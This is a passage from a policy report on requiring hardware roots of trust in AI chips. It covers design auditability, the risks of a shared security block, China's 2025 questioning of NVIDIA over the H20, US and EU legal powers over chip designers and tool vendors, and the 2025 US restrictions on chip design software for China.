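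Finding one particular training run takes more work, because it may use only a small part of the world's chips. Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check 232,000 of them a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This suggests the staffing would be manageable, but only if the owners let the inspectors in.

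### What an open design can prove

Confirming that a chip runs approved firmware won't reveal every problem. The chip maker writes the firmware and might work with the chip's owner to hide a way around the restrictions. The bad firmware would still carry an official signature, so it would look trustworthy.

Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify each other's chips without trusting the companies that designed them. Under the proposal, designers would make three features clear to outsiders: the chip's permanent identity, the mechanism that accepts only signed firmware, and the root of trust's protection against key theft. Shavit recommended open-source roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, because a suspicious government could examine the design for backdoors itself.

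Petrie and Aarne developed this idea in their plan for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, devices that would let AI developers prove how they had used their chips. Under the plan, the devices must contain no secret means of surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify this. They note that a security function spread throughout an accelerator is harder to disable but also harder to audit, because the auditor would need to see much of the company's private design. They suggest a separate block that the designer can publish while keeping the rest of the chip secret. Petrie's thousands of small off-switches would be harder to audit than such a block because they are spread across the chip, even if the design of each one were public.

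A published design allows people to find flaws, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone competent has looked for them. It also doesn't show that a particular chip contains that design. To check that, someone has to compare the published RTL with the layout, and then the layout with the silicon. Public methods are weakest at the second comparison. An open block such as Caliptra also depends on the closed circuits around it, which could interfere with its inputs or ignore its outputs.

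Petrie and Aarne propose reducing how much of the chip outsiders have to trust by putting the security processor in the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator, perhaps in place of the network adapter. The processor could then observe and control that data without relying on reports from the accelerator's internal circuits. Auditors would have less to check, and a company other than the accelerator's designer might be able to supply the block. But an owner could more easily disconnect a block that is off the main chip, so the equipment would need a secure enclosure that reveals tampering or responds by disabling the accelerator. This approach would also leave little role for chip design software or for IP blocks inside the accelerator.

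### Would one shared block spread one flaw?

If most AI chips contained the same block, one mistake could affect all of them. NVIDIA's David Reber Jr. makes a version of this objection in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where he argues that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure and gives hackers an obvious target. His main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while still letting officials read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government access made users distrust it.

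Adding the block through design tools or licensed IP would give attackers more targets. An attacker who altered a vendor's software might weaken the block in many companies' chips before manufacture. Imaging would not reveal this, because the silicon would match the compromised design. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the original design, the tools and the IP blocks are trustworthy. Defences would have to come earlier, through protected software releases, comparison with an independent copy of the RTL and checks with another vendor's tools.

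Supporters of shared designs can reply that private designs also have flaws, and fewer people look for them. When many companies use one block, they can share the cost of reviewing it, and a researcher who finds a problem helps all of them. Private designs can also share a weakness. The Spectre vulnerability, which Reber cites as an example of industry and government responding well, affected processors that Intel, AMD and Arm had designed separately.

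An example shows why both arguments can be right. Suppose five companies with equal sales each design their own block, and each block has a 20 per cent chance of a serious flaw, while a well-reviewed shared block would have a 5 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the companies' mistakes are unrelated.

| | Five private blocks | One shared block |
|---|---|---|
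| Average share of chips with a serious flaw | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that every chip has one | 0.03% | 5% |

A shared block is better on average than separate designs, but its worst failure would be much worse. Sharing a design is easier to justify for a block that only proves identity than for one that can stop a chip. A common flaw in an identity block might let smugglers disguise chips until someone fixed it. If the block can stop a chip, the same kind of flaw might let an attacker shut down most of the world's AI computing at once.

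Several measures could limit the damage. Each chip should have its own secret key, so that stealing one doesn't compromise the rest. Firmware updates could correct some mistakes, though not those in the permanent boot code. A government could approve two or three different blocks, though it would have to review each one. Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring several parties to approve updates, so that an attacker who steals one signing key can't change the rules. The Clipper Chip had few of these protections, and its designers kept the encryption method secret, so its failure is weaker evidence against an open design. It is still a good reason to be cautious about any system in which a small group can override the owner.

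### China's questioning of NVIDIA

The reaction to a suspected backdoor in 2025 gives some idea of how foreign buyers might react to a compulsory block. The suspicion concerned the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The US government halted its sale in April and allowed it again in July. Meanwhile, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, and the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

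*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA on 31 July and told it to explain the H20's alleged "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and said that unnamed US experts considered NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It did not identify a specific backdoor in the H20. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

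Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons like Nvidia's could lead to a formal review, though it is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The US memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023. Some operators of important Chinese infrastructure then had to remove its products, and other companies became wary of buying them.

NVIDIA published Reber's longer reply the following week, in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Reber also used it to urge US policymakers to drop their plans for tracking and shutdown features. He denied that NVIDIA chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware and said they never should. Supporters of such controls sometimes compare them to the feature for finding a lost phone. Reber rejected the comparison because the phone's owner can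 choose whether to use that feature.

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices by 12 August discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security may not have been the only reason. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese scepticism had already grown after US officials described the H20 as outdated and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, NVIDIA's Chinese competitor. The episode therefore can't show how many sales NVIDIA lost because of the backdoor allegation.

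A supplier's assurance is worth little when outsiders can't inspect the chip. Chinese laboratories could study samples of the H20, but published methods would not let them rule out every hidden function in a chip that advanced. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that NVIDIA staff had told him privately they could build the tracking the act calls for. NVIDIA had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The ability to add tracking doesn't mean that existing chips have it, but that distinction may not reassure suspicious buyers.

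Opening the block's design and having it independently tested could help rebut accusations of a secret backdoor, but would also confirm any control the US government openly kept. A Chinese company might accept a block that only proved a chip's identity and location, especially if the company could inspect the design. It would have much less reason to accept one that the US government could use to shut the chip down. Shared control over operating licences might reduce that objection, but a US export rule would be much weaker if the buyer's own government could veto a shutdown.

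## Who could legally require the vendors to do this?

The United States has more legal power over the tool vendors than any other country does, but most of that power applies only when something crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can stop a vendor from supplying foreign customers or set conditions for allowing it. BIS has no clear power over chips that a company designs, manufactures and uses inside the United States. A rule for those chips would probably need a new statute. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass in December 2026, would not cover them.

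### What BIS can demand from a tool or IP vendor

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It covers goods, software and technology, which includes technical information. When Synopsys sends a synthesis tool to a customer in Taiwan, it exports software. When it sends the RTL of a memory controller, it generally exports technology. BIS gives each type of item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether the vendor needs an export licence depends on the ECCN, the destination, the customer and the intended use.

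Vendors can send most design software to friendly countries without an export licence. Since 2022, BIS has applied stricter controls to software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses in its 2-nanometre process. BIS can also add requirements quickly, as it did in May 2025 when it sent letters to the tool vendors.

When a vendor needs an export licence, BIS can attach conditions to the licence. These typically limit who may use the item and for what purpose, or require the exporter to keep records. A condition could perhaps also cover how the product works. For example, BIS might let Synopsys supply a Taiwanese chip designer only with software that rejects AI chip designs that lack an approved root of trust. There appears to be no public example of such a condition, but export licences are mostly confidential.

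To use this power widely, BIS would have to take several steps:

1. It would require export licences for design tools going to AI chip designers in allied countries, where vendors mostly don't need them now.
2. It would write a licence exception, a standing permission that lets companies export without individual approval if they meet its terms. One term would be that the software checks for the block.
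3. The vendors would update their software and put matching terms in their tool licences.
4. BIS would penalise a vendor that supplied the old version.

Time-limited licences for chip design tools usually work through electronic keys that expire, so customers need new keys to keep using the software. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* lists a clarification of the controls on software keys among the changes that BIS made in December 2024. If a vendor needs an export licence to send a renewal key, BIS can affect existing foreign customers, including those that installed the software years ago.

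The biggest problem is that these conditions would apply only to foreign customers. Synopsys could keep selling the unmodified software to NVIDIA, AMD and Google for use in the United States, while a start-up in Taiwan would have to use the restricted version. The rule would affect the American companies only where they had design teams abroad, so it would miss most of the important AI chips, even though it is meant to cover nearly all AI chips.

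### How US tools bring foreign chips under US law

BIS can also regulate some goods that have never been in the United States. Under its foreign direct product rules, US export controls apply to certain foreign-made items produced with specified US technology, software or equipment, which can include chip design software. For example, if a South Korean company designs an AI accelerator with Cadence tools and Samsung manufactures it entirely in South Korea, the company may need a US export licence to sell the chip in a third country.

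BIS has kept this power while changing other parts of its system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips.

The vendors' market position is legally useful even if the vendors do nothing. Because nearly every advanced chip depends on US tools, BIS can set conditions on exporting the finished chip and let the designer decide how to meet them. This is more direct than setting conditions on the tools, and it lets BIS check a physical product instead of software running on someone else's server.

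### Could BIS regulate chips that stay in the United States?

Suppose NVIDIA designs a chip in California, TSMC makes it in Arizona and Microsoft installs it in Texas. The chip never leaves the country, so nobody exports it. NVIDIA's use of design tools in California isn't an export either. BIS does treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, but tool vendors normally deliver finished programs without the source code.

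BIS might have a way around this because foundries in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. A US designer that sends a chip layout to Taiwan is exporting technology, even if all the finished chips come back to American data centres. BIS could require an export licence for the layout and grant one only if the design contained an approved block. Designers could avoid the rule by using a foundry in the United States, where capacity is growing.

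This would also stretch the purpose of the 2018 Act, which Congress wrote to protect national security and foreign policy by controlling what other countries receive. A licence condition whose real aim was to change chips in Texas would be hard to defend on those grounds. But companies would have fewer ways to challenge it, because the Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual public comment requirements and the usual form of court review. They could still bring a constitutional claim or ask Congress to intervene.

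Congress could instead regulate domestic chips directly, and it has required control features in hardware before. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 required new VHS recorders to respond to a particular copy-control technology, which restricted what their owners could record. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to design their networks so that officials with legal authority could intercept calls. It also required equipment manufacturers to offer those companies the necessary features at a reasonable price.

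The 1994 law is the closer precedent for IP licensors because it placed a duty on suppliers as well as network operators. A similar chip law might require designers to include a root of trust and licensors to sell suitable blocks. But the 1994 law does not allow law-enforcement agencies to dictate a specific design. Neither law placed a duty on makers of design software, so extending one to Synopsys or Cadence would be new.

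### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act deals with finished chips that go abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. An article reposted in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) says the committee gave this and two related chip bills significant bipartisan support. In late June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the House defence bill. It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

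Huizenga's text would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow someone to verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted. It can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the definition includes:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
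- periodic statements from a US company or another reliable organisation that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks using signals to a trusted server, through software or firmware;
- other methods that Commerce considers reliable.

A company could therefore comply without adding a circuit, if Commerce accepted audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the word "periodic" does not guarantee surprise inspections, so an owner might have time to move chips before or after a visit. Rehman has no legal training, but this problem is easy to see in the Act's text.

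The duty would probably fall on designers and exporters. The text applies the requirement to the chip and leaves Commerce to clarify which companies are responsible. It does not direct Commerce to apply the requirement to foundries unless they also designed the chip. The text doesn't mention tool vendors, and their software is not a covered product. At most, a vendor might have to supply information, because Commerce could request it from anyone involved in a covered chip's design. An IP licensor fits that description more clearly than a company that only supplied the tools.

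The list of covered products also excludes general-purpose processors, which presumably include NVIDIA's Grace and Arm's AGI CPU. The bill would therefore give Arm little reason to change its data-centre processors.

The table shows when the main steps would be due if the president signed Huizenga's version in late December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
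| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| First assessment of enhanced mechanisms | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Possible requirement for those mechanisms | Two years after that assessment | December 2030 |

The first requirement is very unlikely to involve a new circuit, because Commerce would have to rely on techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law, and a year is too short to design and manufacture a new chip. The bill also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism for chips in the United States.

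The second stage leaves more room for a root of trust. Commerce could require exported chips to include enhanced mechanisms, and the definition allows hardware. The bill doesn't order Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them either, and a separate clause preserves Commerce's other export-control powers. A determined administration might use this stage to demand a hardware root of trust, particularly one that proved identity without restricting use. Four years would be enough to design and manufacture such a chip in the faster cases, but not in the slowest. The administration would still be regulating exported chips and would not need to give orders to the tool vendors.

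Lawmakers have weakened the bill in several ways. According to Rehman, the first version in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to introduce the basic requirement and said that Commerce "shall" require suitable enhancements, whereas the committee version says "may". The March text also required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that failed their checks, but in Huizenga's text that duty is optional.

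The bill's chances improved during the autumn. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in a package of amendments to their defence bill, according to the article on Banks's website. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By November, the bill was one of three chip measures that lawmakers might add to the final defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

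On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the combined bill within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice of methods. The details could still change before Congress votes.

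### Is the industry right that tracking may be infeasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in the private talks that Representative Foster described, NVIDIA's staff answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this."

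NVIDIA has not confirmed his account, but one of its own products supports it. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Faisal reports that NVIDIA will now require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, which can track chips for US government audits. Some of the many companies the association represents may not have an equivalent product. Even so, the objection that tracking is "infeasible" now looks weak when the tracking is done by software.

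This objection would be stronger against a compulsory circuit. NVIDIA can install monitoring software on chips it has already sold, but a new root of trust needs a new design and has to withstand an owner who wants to defeat it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced AI chips and a licence check before a chip could connect. The chip would have to protect a key and stay disconnected until it had permission, so this proposal would create much more demand for a security block than the current bill would.

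### Would it be easier to bind designers or foundries?

BIS already makes foundries assess their customers' chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) created a presumption that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export the chip must treat it as restricted unless it can show otherwise. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains that the original rule gave companies three ways to do this. In outline, they were:

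1. A designer with "approved" or "authorised" status attests that the chip's performance is below the legal limit.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and checks the number of transistors.
3. An approved packaging company checks the number of transistors.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives a transistor limit of 35 billion for exports in 2027, rising to 40 billion from 2029. These limits are for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most AI accelerators use. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses that memory, so it would fail both the transistor and memory tests.

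The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers that lack approved or authorised status. Morrison Foerster says the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the reason for the change is that companies from certain countries might use advanced factories elsewhere to obtain chips without US oversight. The South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes concern that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to handle foreign orders quickly.

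BIS could use a similar presumption for security blocks. A foundry would treat every large AI chip as restricted unless the designer proved it contained an approved root of trust. Only a few foundries can make these chips, and they receive the final layouts. BIS can also regulate foreign foundries, which rely on US equipment and software, through the foreign direct product rules.

But checking a root of trust is far harder than counting transistors, since a foundry could miss a bypass and normally wouldn't see the keys or firmware. The existing presumption also applies only to exports, so it wouldn't cover a foundry in Arizona that delivered chips to a customer in Texas.

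The table compares the companies that a government might bind.

| Party | What it controls | Existing US power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Circuit, firmware and usually key provisioning | Export licences for finished chips | No clear power over chips used in the US |
| Foundry | Masks and manufacture | Presumption about advanced chips | Can't easily verify connections, keys or firmware |
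| Tool vendor | Design software | Export licences for software and renewal keys | Doesn't see the finished chip |
| IP licensor | The blocks it supplies | Export licences for design files | Doesn't control the rest of the chip |

The designer is the best party to hold responsible, because it can make the block work and can't blame a supplier for leaving it disconnected. Foundries would be useful as a second check. Regulating the tool vendors adds the most when a government can't easily reach the designer, such as when the designer is a new foreign company that needs US software. But in that case, BIS can often regulate the resulting chip too.

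### Rewarding companies that include the block

A government could also give companies an incentive to include the block. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, considers exempting chips from some export controls if they have technical limits on harmful use. One limit would require a chip to have a renewable licence to operate. Another would let it communicate only with a fixed set of other chips, so that a customer couldn't combine thousands of them into a large training system.

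Under the November 2026 rule, companies now need an export licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS exempts customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sales. It could use its existing powers to write a similar exemption for chips with an approved security block, because it would be relaxing its own rules. A Malaysian cloud company would then have a reason to ask for such chips, and designers would have a reason to buy the block from Synopsys or Rambus, so the suppliers could sell it without forcing it on anyone.

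Huizenga's text would similarly require Commerce to tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms should be easier to export to some countries. But BIS might not make that decision alone. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule.

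An exemption would need to match the risk that the block addresses. The same rule restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 counts as roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. A block that proves a chip is in Malaysia does not show who is renting the chip, so BIS would have no good reason to relax this restriction for chips that have one.

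The incentive would also not influence companies that don't need easier exports, such as a cloud company that designs chips for its own American data centres. If BIS approved a weak block, it might let more chips go to risky destinations than it does now. The government would therefore have to test the block thoroughly before offering the exemption, much as it would before making the block compulsory.

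### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Arm has its headquarters in Cambridge, so British export law matters as well as American law. The Export Control Act 2002 lets the government restrict transfers of technology from Britain. In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm had decided not to sell its most advanced Neoverse designs to Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

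In one respect Britain could do more with export controls than the United States could, because most of Arm's important customers are outside Britain. A licence condition could in principle apply to nearly all of them, including American companies. But Britain would have to require export licences for ordinary sales to close allies, which would be a drastic change and damage a leading British company. Arm also has design teams in the United States and elsewhere and might supply some customers from there. The condition would still cover only Arm's own circuits, which many accelerators don't need.

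Germany has limited power over Siemens's chip design software, even though Siemens is a German company. Siemens built this business by buying Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company, in 2017, and the division still has its headquarters there. The United States can control exports from Oregon directly. German and EU export rules apply to software that Siemens sends out of the European Union, but they don't give the German government an obvious way to change what Siemens supplies from Oregon to an American customer.

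The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products sold in the EU, including those made there. It entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main product requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Act puts some chips in special categories. Microprocessors, microcontrollers, application-specific chips and programmable chips with security-related functions are "important products" in Class I. Their manufacturers can do their own assessments if they fully apply suitable EU standards, and otherwise generally need an outside assessment. Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers are in Class II and need an outside assessment or an approved certificate. Secure elements, the small chips used in products such as smart cards, are in a separate "critical"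 category. An AI accelerator's category would depend on its core function, so adding a root of trust would not automatically move it into one of these categories.

None of this requires a particular root of trust, although the Act's penalties may encourage designers to license a proven one. Manufacturers must also check the third-party components they use, which favours well-documented blocks. The Act applies to design software as a product, which could help protect the tools from attackers, but it doesn't require the tools to add security circuits to customers' chips.

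A block for enforcing export controls might even conflict with the Act, which requires products to protect their programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised, where the risk assessment makes this relevant. An identity block that the owner could inspect should meet this requirement easily. A block that let a foreign government change the chip's settings or shut it down against the owner's wishes would be much harder to reconcile with the requirement. European regulators might have to decide whether companies could sell that chip in the EU.

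## What did the 2025 US restrictions on design software for China show?

BIS has already acted through the design software vendors once, during a dispute with China. In May 2025 it stopped Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens from supplying most design software to Chinese customers without an export licence, and it lifted the restriction in July. All three companies complied within days. But they only had to withhold a product, which is much simpler than adding a circuit to their customers' chips, and the restriction lasted less than six weeks.

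### Controls before 2025

In 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an export control on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off, and in this design it completely surrounds the channel that carries the current, which makes very small transistors easier to control. Foundries need this design at about 3 nanometres and below. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, had agreed in December 2021 to restrict the software. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) created a new export control classification number (ECCN) for it, 3D006, which took effect on 14 October 2022.

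This ECCN covers software that is "specially designed" for developing gate-all-around chips and that either takes a design from RTL to finished layout or optimises the design's power or timing. A vendor needs an export licence to send this software to China and many other countries.

BIS had trouble working out which products met this description. It acknowledged in the rule that vendors don't make separate tools for each type of chip, and that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a tool is specially designed for one kind of transistor. BIS therefore delayed this part of the rule by 60 days and asked the industry which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around designs. A rule about security blocks would raise a similar problem. Engineers use the same synthesis program for an AI accelerator and a network switch, so BIS would have to define the chips it wanted to cover, and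 the vendor would need some way to recognise them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect that December, confirmed that a vendor needs an export licence if it knows that a customer will use its software to design an advanced chip that will be made in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Because this restriction depends on where the chip is made, a Chinese company that planned to have TSMC make its chip in Taiwan could still buy most tools, unless another restriction applied to it.

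The rule also settled that a renewal key for a time-limited tool licence has the same ECCN as the software it opens. A vendor may therefore need an export licence to provide a renewal key even if it didn't need one for the original sale. An existing export licence for the software normally covers the keys until it expires, but not upgrades.

The table compares these controls with the letters that BIS sent in May 2025.

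| Control | Software covered | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 3D006, from October 2022 | Tools specially designed for gate-all-around chips | Those in China and many other countries |
| End-use rule, as clarified in December 2024 | Chip design software generally | Those designing advanced chips for manufacture in China or another embargoed country |
| Letters of May 2025 | Ordinary design software and related technology | Anyone in China, and Chinese military users elsewhere |

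### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed an export licence for design software and technology under ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Vendors had normally been able to sell these less sensitive products to Chinese civilian companies without a licence. BIS said there was an unacceptable risk that the products would be put to military use, according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*.

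BIS contacted Siemens's software company on the same day. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) confirmed on 4 June that Siemens had restricted access to products in both categories.

Synopsys published its quarterly results and a forecast for the rest of the year on 28 May. Its letter arrived on 29 May, six days after the others, and Synopsys (2025) suspended the forecast the same day. Its shares lost more than 10 per cent over two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). They fell only 1.6 per cent on 29 May, so most of the drop came the day before, presumably because investors had heard about the restrictions. Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) reports that the company stopped selling in China while it was still unclear what the restrictions covered.

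BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company about an additional export licence requirement. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that such a letter binds its recipient just as a published regulation does, but doesn't apply to anyone else. BIS had usually used these letters to restrict sales to particular organisations, but in April 2025 it used one to restrict NVIDIA's H20, and in May it restricted sales of design software to every company in China.

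The letters probably affected IP blocks as well as tools. In a separate case about earlier Cadence exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security classified the software and design technology Cadence had sold under categories including 3D991 and 3E991, and said the technology included IP. Public accounts name only the three tool vendors as recipients, not Arm, so a Chinese designer could probably still have licensed an Arm core, subject to the existing controls.

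BIS cited a military reason for the letters, but they also gave the US government something to bargain with. China dominates the supply of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, and the two countries were negotiating over China's restrictions on exporting them. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis saw the letters as consistent with a wider effort to put pressure on China in those talks, and said the administration might withdraw them if relations improved. On 9 and 10 June, negotiators in London agreed on the outline of a deal covering rare earths and US export restrictions.

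BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July with immediate effect, and Synopsys began restoring its customers' access. Cadence also began restoring access, according to the filing in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. A day later, Hemmelgarn said in a second statement that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support. The restrictions had lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens, and 34 for Synopsys.

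None of these company statements gives a reason for the change. Nothing made public explains why Chinese customers would have posed an unacceptable military risk in May but not in July. The trade talks are a much more convincing explanation.

### What could Chinese designers still do?

Kirkland & Ellis advised that the letters did not affect tools that vendors had already exported and customers had installed on their own computers in China. A design team could therefore keep simulating its RTL, running synthesis and checking its layout, but the vendors couldn't send updates or patches, or provide other services.

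The effect would have depended on the project. A team using a stable version of the software for an older manufacturing process might hardly have noticed, but a team preparing a chip for a new process would have been worse off, because foundries revise their process design kits and the software has to be updated to match. If a fault in the software had stopped a chip from passing sign-off, the team couldn't have asked the vendor for a fix.

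Expired keys would have caused the most trouble. Under the December 2024 rule, a vendor needed an export licence to renew a key while the letters were in force. The companies have not said how many customers lost access this way, but a simple calculation gives an idea. If keys last three years and their expiry dates are spread evenly, the share that expires during a ban is:

- 40 days: 40 ÷ 1,095, or about 4 per cent
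- one year: about 33 per cent
- three years: all of them

If keys last only a year, about 11 per cent would expire within 40 days. In either case, BIS ended the ban long before most customers would have needed a new key.

A rule requiring vendors to supply only modified tools would take effect just as slowly, unless the government also made vendors disable existing copies. BIS did not attempt this in 2025.

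### Effects on the vendors' sales

Synopsys's sales in China fell by 18 per cent in its 2025 financial year, which ended in the autumn, according to AlphaStreet's *Synopsys, Inc (SNPS) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Excluding Ansys, which Synopsys bought that summer, they fell by 22 per cent. The letters can directly account for less than half of the fall.

Synopsys's sales in China were already falling before the letters arrived. Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* reports that they fell 29 per cent from a year earlier in the company's latest quarter, apparently the one that ended on 30 April. Analysts at the time expected a 16 per cent fall over the full year, to $830 million, which implies about $990 million the year before. Synopsys's previous financial year had eight extra days, which would explain about 2 percentage points of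 that expected decline.

To estimate the largest direct effect the letters could have had, suppose that Synopsys earned its Chinese revenue evenly through the year and lost all of it for 34 days:

- 34 ÷ 365 = 9.3 per cent of a year's revenue
- 9.3 per cent of $990 million = about $92 million

A 22 per cent fall is about $218 million. Even on this extreme assumption, more than half of the decline must have come from other causes or from indirect effects, such as customers postponing projects or choosing another supplier after the ban. Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys's chief executive, blamed the cumulative impact of several years of restrictions and contrasted the market with 2020 and 2021, when many Chinese start-ups were spending heavily.

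The IP business may have suffered more from these indirect effects. DIGITIMES reports that Synopsys's IP revenue fell by 8 per cent, to $428 million, in the quarter that included the entire ban. Ghazi gave three reasons: first the China restrictions, then problems with a major foundry customer and the company's own choices about which blocks to develop. IP customers choose a supplier for each new chip, so Synopsys could permanently lose a sale if even a short ban came while a customer was choosing. Futurum's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* adds that management saw business moving to local alternatives where export restrictions applied.

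Cadence received a nearly identical letter and was restricted for six days longer, yet its sales in China rose that year. The table shows the quarterly shares from Cadence (2026).

| Quarter | China's share of Cadence's revenue |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 13% |
| January to March 2025 | 11% |
| April to June 2025 | 9% |
| July to September 2025 | 18% |
| October to December 2025 | 12% |

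Timing partly explains the low second-quarter figure. According to AlphaStreet's *Cadence Design Systems, Inc (CDNS) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the restrictions were still in place when the quarter closed on 30 June, so Cadence had to pause some Chinese revenue and remove the related orders from its backlog. BIS lifted the restrictions two days later. Cadence's revenue from China works out to about $115 million of its $1.275 billion total in the second quarter, and about $240 million of around $1.3 billion in the third. Across both quarters, China's share was between 13 and 14 per cent, about the same as at the end of 2024.

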